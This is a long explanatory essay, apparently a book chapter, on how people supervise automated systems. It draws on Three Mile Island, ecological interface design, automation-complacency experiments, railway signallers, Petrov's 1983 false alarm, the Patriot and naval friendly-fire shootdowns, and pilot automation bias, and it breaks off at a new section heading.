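The reactor's cooling water ran at between 500 and 600°F, and only high pressure kept it from boiling. A tank of water and steam, called the pressuriser, kept the pressure steady. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to watch the level in the pressuriser instead, and to take a high enough level as a sign that the system had enough water.

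At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure rose, and within seconds automatic systems opened a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser and shut the reactor down. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open.

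Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressuriser was rising fast. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which they called "going solid". Without a cushion of steam, the pressure is hard to control and can damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

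The system was actually losing water. As steam escaped through the open valve, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The new steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, raising the level there even though the total was falling. By the Kemeny commission's figures, 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what the system held. The average loss of 320 gallons a minute was over three times the reduced flow coming in, but only about a third of what the emergency pumps had been supplying.

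Other signs pointed to the leak, but nearly all of them had a plausible innocent explanation.

| What the crew saw | How they understood it | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve light off | The relief valve had closed | The power to the valve was off, but the valve had stuck |
| Rising level in the pressuriser | Too much water in the system | Steam elsewhere was pushing water into the pressuriser |
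| Hot drain pipe below the valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening, and a small leak they already knew about | Steam was still flowing through the pipe |
| Vibrating coolant pumps | A risk of damage to the pumps, which they switched off | The pumps were moving a mixture of water and steam |
| Falling pressure | No good explanation | The open valve |

At 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor from the next shift had joined them, the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then much of the core had been out of the water. Engineers who examined the core in the 1980s found that about half of it had melted.

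### Why experienced people got it wrong

All four men on duty at Three Mile Island had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, and their experience helped to mislead them. In normal running, and in the faults they had practised, a high level in the pressuriser meant there was plenty of water in the reactor's cooling system. That cue became invalid in one kind of accident, a leak at the top of the pressuriser. Their training simulator could not reproduce a rising level together with falling pressure, so practice on it could only strengthen their trust in the cue.

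In September 1977, the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water when the level rose. That reactor was running at 9% power, and the crew found the leak before it did any harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned in writing that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

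The display and the training contributed to the accident in different ways. The light hid the leak, and one that showed the valve's true position would probably have led the crew to close the backup valve within minutes. But the leak alone need not have harmed the reactor, since the commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. They cut the flow because they had been trained to avoid going solid. Within five minutes, they had trusted a misleading indicator and overruled an automatic system that was responding correctly.

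The rest of the control room made it harder for the crew to recheck their diagnosis. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the important ones. The gauges for the tank that collected water from the relief valve would have revealed the leak, but they were on the back of the panel. Still, the crew had about two hours to reconsider, far more than most supervisors of automated systems get. They kept their first diagnosis because they used it to interpret each new sign.

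Operators miss their own wrong diagnoses in simulators too. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) summarises David Woods's analysis of 99 simulated nuclear emergencies with 23 experienced crews. The crews caught about half of their slips, such as operating the wrong control, but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were noticed only when someone with a fresh view arrived. Accounts of Three Mile Island, however, rely on testimony that the operators gave after they knew the outcome, and a reader who also knows it will find the signs clearer than they were at the time.

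### Skills, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen provided terms for describing such mistakes in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), which divides behaviour into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs no conscious control, such as turning a knob to hold a needle on a mark. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar sign prompts a learned response, such as opening a valve when the needle drops below the mark. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits and the person has to work out what is happening from an understanding of how the system works. They may ask, for example, whether a low reading means a leak or a faulty meter.

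An operator can use the same meter at any of the three levels. The levels don't correspond exactly to fast and slow thinking, because an operator can apply a rule instantly or follow it line by line from a manual. Knowledge-based behaviour, however, is always deliberate, and people tend to avoid the effort if a rule seems to fit.

At Three Mile Island, the operators applied a rule (if the water level is high, cut the flow) in a situation that required reasoning from knowledge of the plant. Their pressure and temperature gauges, read together, would have shown that the water was boiling. Water at 580°F, for example, stays liquid at the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch but boils below roughly 1,330. To detect boiling, an operator had to suspect it, read both gauges and compare the readings with a steam table. After the accident, US regulators required plants to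 display the margin to boiling and to show the actual position of relief valves.

### Displays that show a plant's physics

Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente turned this idea into a general method in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992). An ecological display lets operators directly see the physical constraints on a plant, such as the conservation of mass and energy. A conventional display mostly shows individual sensor readings and leaves operators to work out how they relate. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to be able to work at the two easier levels most of the time without being misled by signs that are usually but not always valid. They also wanted the same display to help operators reason about unfamiliar events.

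A water tank is the simplest example. If I is the flow in, O the flow out and R the rate at which the stored volume is growing, then the unexplained loss is

L = I − O − R.

In a sound tank with accurate sensors, L is zero. Suppose ten litres a minute flow in and seven flow out. The volume should grow by three litres a minute, so if it grows by only one, two litres a minute are unaccounted for. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar at the top of the tank and the outflow as a bar at the bottom, and join their ends with a line. The line's slope shows how fast the level should be changing. If the line slopes one way and the level moves the other, the operator can see that something is wrong without doing the subtraction.

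Vicente's group tested the method on a small computer simulation in which people pump and heat water to meet changing demands. In the longest of these experiments, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had six people run the simulation almost daily for six months, three with a conventional display and three with an ecological one. In normal operation the two groups took about the same time on average, but the ecological group was more consistent. People with the conventional display still had occasional runs that took far longer than usual. The ecological group also handled faults better.

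In a later report on the same study, Christoffersen and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how people used the display. Those who thought about what it showed came to understand the process and performed well, while those who learned only to react to its shapes could end up with shallow knowledge and poor performance. The study also had only three people per display, too few to separate the display's effect from differences in people's abilities.

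Burns and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008), had licensed operators use ecological displays, traditional displays and a modern design built around users' needs in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. On both measures of how well operators understood the state of the plant, the ecological displays helped in scenarios for which the plant had no written procedure, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem. They gave no consistent benefit when a procedure existed, and on individual measures the operators using them sometimes did worse.

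This is roughly what the theory predicts, since operators with a procedure already have a rule to follow, and the display matters most when they don't. It also means the gain comes mostly in rare events, where it is hardest to measure. A designer cannot easily tell from a few hours in a simulator whether an ecological display would prevent an accident that happens once in decades.

The method also depends heavily on sensors. In the tank, a faulty flow meter produces the same unexplained loss as a leak. Reising and Sanderson (2004) studied this with a simulated pasteurising plant and stated their result in the paper's title, *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface*. At Three Mile Island, a display of the water balance would have needed a measurement of the flow through the relief valve. If it had calculated that flow from the command sent to the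 valve, it would have shown zero and been as wrong as the light.

### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

People need good displays partly because they lack the internal signal for a machine's errors that they have for their own. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people chose quickly among ten responses and corrected all their mistakes without feedback. Recordings of brain activity show a distinct response about 80 milliseconds after a person makes such an error. One theory is that the brain compares the intended movement with the actual one. A supervisor has no intended movement to compare with a machine's action, and Somon and colleagues note that researchers know little about how people detect a system's errors.

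Supervisors must therefore keep looking for outside signs, and several experiments have tested how well they do this. In two experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the gauges for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

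*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail an experiment of this design with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) when its reliability was high and nine (56.25%) when it was low, and participants had to catch the rest. The group with changing reliability was soon detecting more than 80% of the failures left to them, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

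More practice with failures cannot easily explain the difference. Over the ten blocks with working automation, each person met 70 failures if reliability was constantly low, 45 if it changed, and 20 if it was constantly high. The two constant-reliability subgroups did not differ significantly from each other, and together they did worse than the changing-reliability group. The subgroups were small, so a moderate difference between them could have gone undetected. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who meet unchanging automation form an opinion of it early and then stop revising that opinion.

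The feedback was also poor. When participants caught a failure, the needle jumped back to the centre and stayed still for a moment. When they missed one, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds, and nobody told them they had missed it. Someone who missed most of the failures could easily have believed there were very few.

"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for what these people did. The experimenters had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel while also supervising the automation. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the problem was how people divided their attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that missed failures cannot prove complacency. Researchers have to measure how often people check, because even someone who checks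 as often as they should will miss some failures.

Real automation is also far more reliable than the system in these experiments, which even at its best failed every five minutes on average. The finding suggests that a long run without failures makes a supervisor less likely to notice the next one. It doesn't justify occasionally making good automation worse, which Bainbridge had warned against.

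### Meeting failures in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, directly measured how people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, the aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could accept the diagnosis immediately or first open the readings that would confirm or refute it, and the researchers recorded which readings they opened.

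In training, everyone learned that the aid could make mistakes, and half also experienced some. Later, after a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one.

Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more of the relevant readings than those who had only heard a warning, but they did not check everything they needed to. Participants who followed the false diagnosis had generally checked less than those who rejected it. Incomplete checking did not always lead to a wrong decision, since a person may happen to check the one reading that matters. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions the training would prevent or how long its effect would last.

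Participants in the earlier flight simulation met failures frequently, and many still missed them. Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. In the life-support simulation, a wrong repair left the fault in place, so a trainee who trusted a bad diagnosis soon found out. In the flight simulation, a missed failure disappeared by itself. Bahner and colleagues' participants also had a specific check to make at a specific moment, which is easier to keep up than continuous watching.

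This kind of training makes people check more often, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at telling a right diagnosis from a wrong one at a glance. Trainers would also have to choose which failures to include. The Three Mile Island crew had trained on many faults but not on the one they faced, and trainees who have seen the aid name the wrong fault may still not expect it to miss a fault completely.

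### Railway signallers who step in

Most research on trust in automation has used students and simulations. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced railway signallers at work in four British control centres. The signallers' Automated Route Setting system (ARS) sets the points and signals for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so a signaller who expects a bad decision has to act beforehand, by setting the route manually or by blocking the automation on a stretch of track.

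The researchers observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. Every five seconds, an observer noted what the signaller was doing. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea, though nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes. Individuals varied widely, even on the same workstation at the same time of day. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%.

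Signallers also sat up and watched the screens closely around the times when they intervened, and sat back when they expected little to happen. They were still taking in information while sitting back, since some interventions followed these spells. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this is an efficient way to divide effort. It resembles skilled intuition more than the steady decline in attention that laboratory studies describe, but it works only if the signaller knows when trouble is likely.

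Each signaller then rated ARS on 19 statements. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Compared with the signallers who had intervened most on the same workstation, those who had intervened least said they better understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found its intentions clearer and its behaviour more predictable, and trusted it more overall. The two groups did not differ in their ratings of its competence. They did differ on one statement about reliability, but their ratings of understanding differed more consistently.

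This is consistent with the laboratory finding that reliability matters. Experimenters can give different people automation of different reliability, but the signallers all used the same system and knew its record well, so reliability could not explain much of the difference between them.

The statistical evidence is also thin. The comparison included only 19 signallers, with eight in the low-intervention group and five in the high one. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, for a total of 57 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, seven of which concerned intervention. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain any single result.

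The study also did not test what the signallers knew. They rated their own understanding, and a confident signaller may rate his highly even if it is poor. The observers did not record whether each intervention reduced or increased delays. A signaller who rarely intervened may have known exactly when ARS would work well enough without him, or he may have stopped questioning it.

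## Missile-warning and air-defence crews

Railway signallers see their automation make poor decisions often enough to learn when to expect them. People who watch for missiles may never see a real attack in their careers, and when an alarm sounds they have minutes or seconds to decide whether to believe it. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly rejected a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. In 2003 and 2024, American crews mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down.

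### Petrov and the five missiles

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads as they rose above the horizon, which gave the country's leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Soviet Union had recently added Oko, a network of satellites that watched American missile bases for the hot exhaust of a launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that Oko could extend the warning to about 30 minutes.

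Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". He recalled in BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that at first he could not move. His instructions were to rely on the computer and report the attack, but he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, by which time real missiles would have landed.

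The false alarm came at a time when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board.

Petrov later described having "a funny feeling in my gut" (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He also had reasons to doubt the alert, and RFE/RL lists three: it seemed odd that the United States would attack with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

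Petrov said his main reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). His briefings had always described an American attack as massive, since a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back.

He also had reason to distrust Oko. The military had put it into service before it was ready, and Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that 12 Oko satellites had already failed. However, a satellite that stops working has a different fault from one that reports false launches.

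The lack of radar confirmation was the weakest of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. If the satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and the radars gave 15, the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) puts Petrov's decision time at 10 minutes, so he should have expected empty radar screens during that time whether or not the attack was real. Empty screens could be evidence of a false alarm only later, while he waited.

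Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana happened to line up, and high clouds probably reflected the light into the satellite's sensors. As more clouds caught the light, the computer reported more launches. All five warnings had the same cause, although they looked like repeated confirmation.

### How much depended on one officer

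Headlines have called Petrov the man who saved the world. In the usual version, Soviet leaders would have fired back if he had reported an attack. BBC News calls retaliation almost certain in the political climate of the time, while the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) says only that the leaders could have ordered it.

Specialists also disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, who believed that leaders would have retaliated if told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide. It also cites Pavel Podvig, who thinks Petrov did the right thing but notes that at least three more levels of command would have assessed the warning. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on a warning alone. At most,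 its leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to fire, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House likewise describes a preliminary command as the step that Petrov's report may have prevented.

Petrov may not have been able to keep the alarm from his superiors. Russia Matters reports that the system sent its alerts to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. If so, his contribution was to tell people who already knew about the alarm that it was false.

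Podvig's argument is based on how the Soviet command system worked, which is better evidence than a general sense that the times were dangerous. But frightened leaders might have departed from their plans. Petrov probably reduced the risk of a terrible mistake, but the claim that he alone prevented a war goes beyond the evidence. He said in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

### What Petrov had practised

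No crew has practised on real nuclear attacks, so none can have learned from experience how the first minutes of one would look on a screen. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a crew's intuition about whether an attack is real should deserve little trust.

Petrov had practice with the Oko warning system. He was deputy head of the department responsible for its combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting its software. He took regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker to stay familiar with how it worked, and according to Chatham House he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. The strength of the alert, which might have convinced someone else, made him suspicious. He told BBC News that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed it, and that he doubted whether one could pass them all under those circumstances.

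Petrov knew little about how a nuclear war begins, but he knew how his computer behaved and could notice when it behaved strangely. Many supervisors lack this kind of knowledge. Petrov's expertise was fractionated, meaning that it supported some of his judgments but not others. He doubted the reliability rating because of his experience, but his belief that nobody would attack with five missiles was an inference about American strategy that he had no way to test.

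Chatham House concludes that both fast and slow thinking contributed to Petrov's decision. That seems right, although the evidence comes from interviews he gave years later, because the incident stayed secret until the 1990s. Like the fire officers in Klein's study, he may have worked out some of his reasons afterwards. He also said he was never sure and put the odds at 50-50. His doubt does not count against his judgement, since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

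Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack. He said they were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, while he was the only one on the team with a civilian education. Blair also thought Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. No other officer faced the same alarm, so Petrov's belief about his colleagues cannot be checked.

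### What an alarm is worth

A supervisor who has never seen an attack can still reason about how rare attacks and false alarms are. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an attack is a = 1 in 10,000, that the system never misses one, and that the chance of a false alarm is f = 1 in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is very nearly

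P(attack, given an alarm) = a / (a + f) = 0.0001 / 0.0011, or about 9%.

Attacks are so rare that even when a system gives a false alarm only once in 1,000 nights, about ten in every eleven of its alarms are false.

The number of missiles adds information. Let s be the share of attacks that would begin with five missiles, and t the share of false alarms that would show five. Then

P(attack, given an alarm showing five missiles) = a × s / (a × s + f × t).

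If only 1 attack in 100 would begin with five missiles and every false alarm shows five, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.1%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumptions | Chance of attack after any alarm | Chance of attack after an alarm showing five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 0.1% |
| Political tension makes an attack ten times as likely | 50% | 1% |
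| Only 1 false alarm in 10 shows five missiles | 9% | 1% |
| Half of all attacks would begin with five missiles | 9% | 5% |

Petrov's main argument was good if a small first strike was as unlikely as he thought, but nobody could measure that likelihood. An enemy might have started with a few missiles aimed at command centres, and in that case the argument would have been much weaker. Timing also matters, because five detected missiles in the first minute could be the start of a larger attack. A count still at five several minutes later is better evidence of a false alarm.

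The calculation also shows how repeated warnings can mislead. If the five reports had been independent, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all five were false would have been one in a thousand trillion. But clouds that reflect the sun into a sensor once can easily do so again, so the four reports after the first added almost no further evidence.

Even when an attack is unlikely, an officer has to consider the consequences of a mistake before dismissing the alarm. Reporting a false attack may help to start a war, while dismissing a real one may leave leaders too little time to respond. How low the probability must be before he dismisses the alarm depends on what his superiors would do with his report, and Blair and Podvig disagree about that.

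### The danger of learning from one success

Petrov made the right call once, but if the odds were 50-50, half the officers who made the same call in the same circumstances would have been wrong. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen, like the nurse who dismisses every sepsis alert, would also have a perfect record so far, because no nuclear attack has followed an alarm.

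His reasoning would also have failed in other incidents. In 1979, computer errors at several American military headquarters produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles, and the United States prepared its nuclear bombers for take-off. In 1960, a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and signalled a large-scale attack. An officer who had learned that real attacks are massive would have had more reason to believe both warnings.

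In 1979, radar and satellite reports exposed the mistake. The Soviet Union apparently drew a similar lesson from Petrov's alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, it seems to have dedicated another satellite, the year after the alarm, to watching the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once. An independent sensor is a more dependable safeguard than relying on a software engineer happening to be on shift.

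Petrov's commander praised him at first, but investigators then questioned him about not writing down what was happening, and the military reprimanded him for errors in the logbook. He believed they wanted to blame a person for flaws in the hardware. Any colleague who heard about this could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to trust the computer.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its history. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s.

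The Patriot has two main modes: semi-automatic, in which an operator must authorise a launch, and automatic, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder.

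Hawley calls the Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous cases badly. In automatic mode, operators also had few chances to influence the decision to fire. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then reduced the experience and training of its crews. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers of relying on automatic mode, but could not persuade the people responsible for the system to be more cautious.

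During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they shot the aircraft down.

Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot missile homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead.

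The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. In ordinary English, making something ready means preparing to use it, and in semi-automatic mode he would still have had a chance to decide whether to fire. The precaution that commanders added after the Tornado incident had turned a preparatory order into an order to fire, so a practised crew could follow it quickly and correctly and still destroy a friendly aircraft.

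Hawley counts 11 engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is 18%, although with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 50%. Even a 2% rate is hard to reconcile with the Army's position that crews should trust the system without question.

### Who was to blame for the F-18

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. It found enough evidence after the launch for him to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit the F-18.

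Both sides could be partly right. The evidence may have been available, but the director may not have learned to look for it in the few seconds he had. A fairer test would be to show recordings of the incident to similar officers who did not know how it ended, and count how many aborted the missile. If most of them let it continue, a reprimand would single out one officer for a weakness that most of them shared. Hawley mentions no such test.

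The general responsible for Army air defence asked Hawley how to keep crews vigilant at the right time, describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect such vigilance, for reasons similar to Bainbridge's. He recommends that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. Training should give them hard cases and a deep understanding of how the system decides, instead of drilling them in fixed procedures until they become as brittle as the software. Designers should test prototypes with expert operators early enough to change how people and automation share control.

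| Hawley's advice | What the Army had done by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Accept that the system can be wrong | Accepted this and added oversight of decisions to fire |
| Teach crews when to check the system | Taught them to question its identifications, and practised incidents like those of 2003 |
| Train crews for longer and on harder cases | Added material to old courses without making them much longer |
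| Keep crews in the job until they are expert | Continued to move people on too soon |
| Test designs with operators early | Left most testing until late, when little could change |

According to Hawley, similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. This fits the experiments in which training that included failures made people check more, but not enough.

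Hawley had warned of these problems, so he has a stake in showing he was right, and he gives no figures for the later tests. But he wrote his warning 11 years before the shootdowns, and an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

US policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than having a person at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He would still keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

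After a Patriot unit shot down an F-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in combat, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protects friendly aircraft, but permission may come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came in that war, so the rule was never tested against one.

### USS Vincennes

A crew can also misjudge a target when the machine has measured it correctly. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Texas Standard, people watching the display thought an F-14 fighter was descending to attack the ship. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing.

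The crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats and was expecting an attack from the air. Unlike the crews in the Patriot shootdowns, who needed to doubt the system, this crew needed to read its system more carefully, so teaching supervisors to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its accompanying ships in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, responded to American air strikes with drones and cruise missiles. The attack came sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. As the carrier's jets returned to land, the crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The two people in one jet ejected just before the missile hit. The missile aimed at the other jet passed one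 or two plane lengths behind it. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. It identified failures of equipment, training and judgement, which are easier to understand separately.

The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which recognises friendly aircraft from their coded radio signals, kept failing in several ways. So did Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a radar plane overhead was having problems and that the cruiser had restricted its own radar while a helicopter landed.

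Faulty equipment is less dangerous if the crew knows about it. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared as unknown contacts. Seck reports that people on the Gettysburg also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

Another invented example shows how much this ignorance could matter. Suppose that 5% of approaching contacts are missiles, which never send a friendly signal, and the rest are friendly aircraft. If IFF recognises 99% of the friendly aircraft, a contact without a signal has about an 84% chance of being a missile. If IFF recognises only half of them, the chance is about 10%, but the screen looks the same. The people using the missing signal did not know that it had become a poor cue, like the valve light at Three Mile Island.

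Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. A 10% chance might still have justified firing if a missile could have sunk the ship and there had been no time to check.

Poor training made it harder for them to use that information. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had rejoined the group only days before, and its crew took no part in planning the air strikes. One official told the investigators that a joint exercise had been too short for people to find out what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along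 with poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake.

The investigators criticised the captain's judgement most strongly. They found that he had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted others for failing to notice warning signs or voice concerns, and for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Although someone had radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

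These findings also come from people who knew the outcome, so Hawley's complaint about hindsight could apply. But the investigators had evidence beyond the captain's final decision. The equipment faults had been visible for weeks, and many people had a chance to report them or question the identification. The admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa accepted part of the blame because he had not properly assessed the combined risk of poor equipment and an unpractised group.

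The IFF problem also affected other ships, so it cannot fully explain why the Gettysburg fired. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to fix faults in the combat system that such ships use, and has started 15 training initiatives. A much cheaper precaution would be to have every new watch check whether IFF is working before relying on a missing signal.

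## Pilots and drivers who must take over within seconds

Airline pilots and the drivers of partly automated cars spend much of their time watching a machine steer. When it fails, they may have only seconds to work out what is wrong and take over. They usually have years of practice at flying or driving, unlike missile-warning crews, who never face a real attack in training. The early experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that this practice protects them against it.

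### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a simulator and made the automation fail. The pilots normally flew airliners with glass cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the warning system gave a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could help confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

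Pilots in this study and a later one also remembered evidence that had never appeared. According to *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009), they recalled several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier calls this phantom memory. It is also a reason for caution about interview studies, such as those of fire officers and neonatal nurses, because experts can sincerely report cues that were not there.

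These pilots made the error despite their experience. Mosier thinks experience can even make the error more likely, because a pilot who knows what an engine fire looks like may fill in the missing signs. The experiment couldn't test this because no novices flew the same scenario. The pilots also had some reason to act on the fire message, since an airliner can usually fly safely with one engine shut down, while a real fire can destroy the plane. But they didn't follow the rule they had stated themselves.

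Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may simply feel more responsible and check more, so an airline may not get the same effect by telling pilots they are accountable.

### Students with and without an aid

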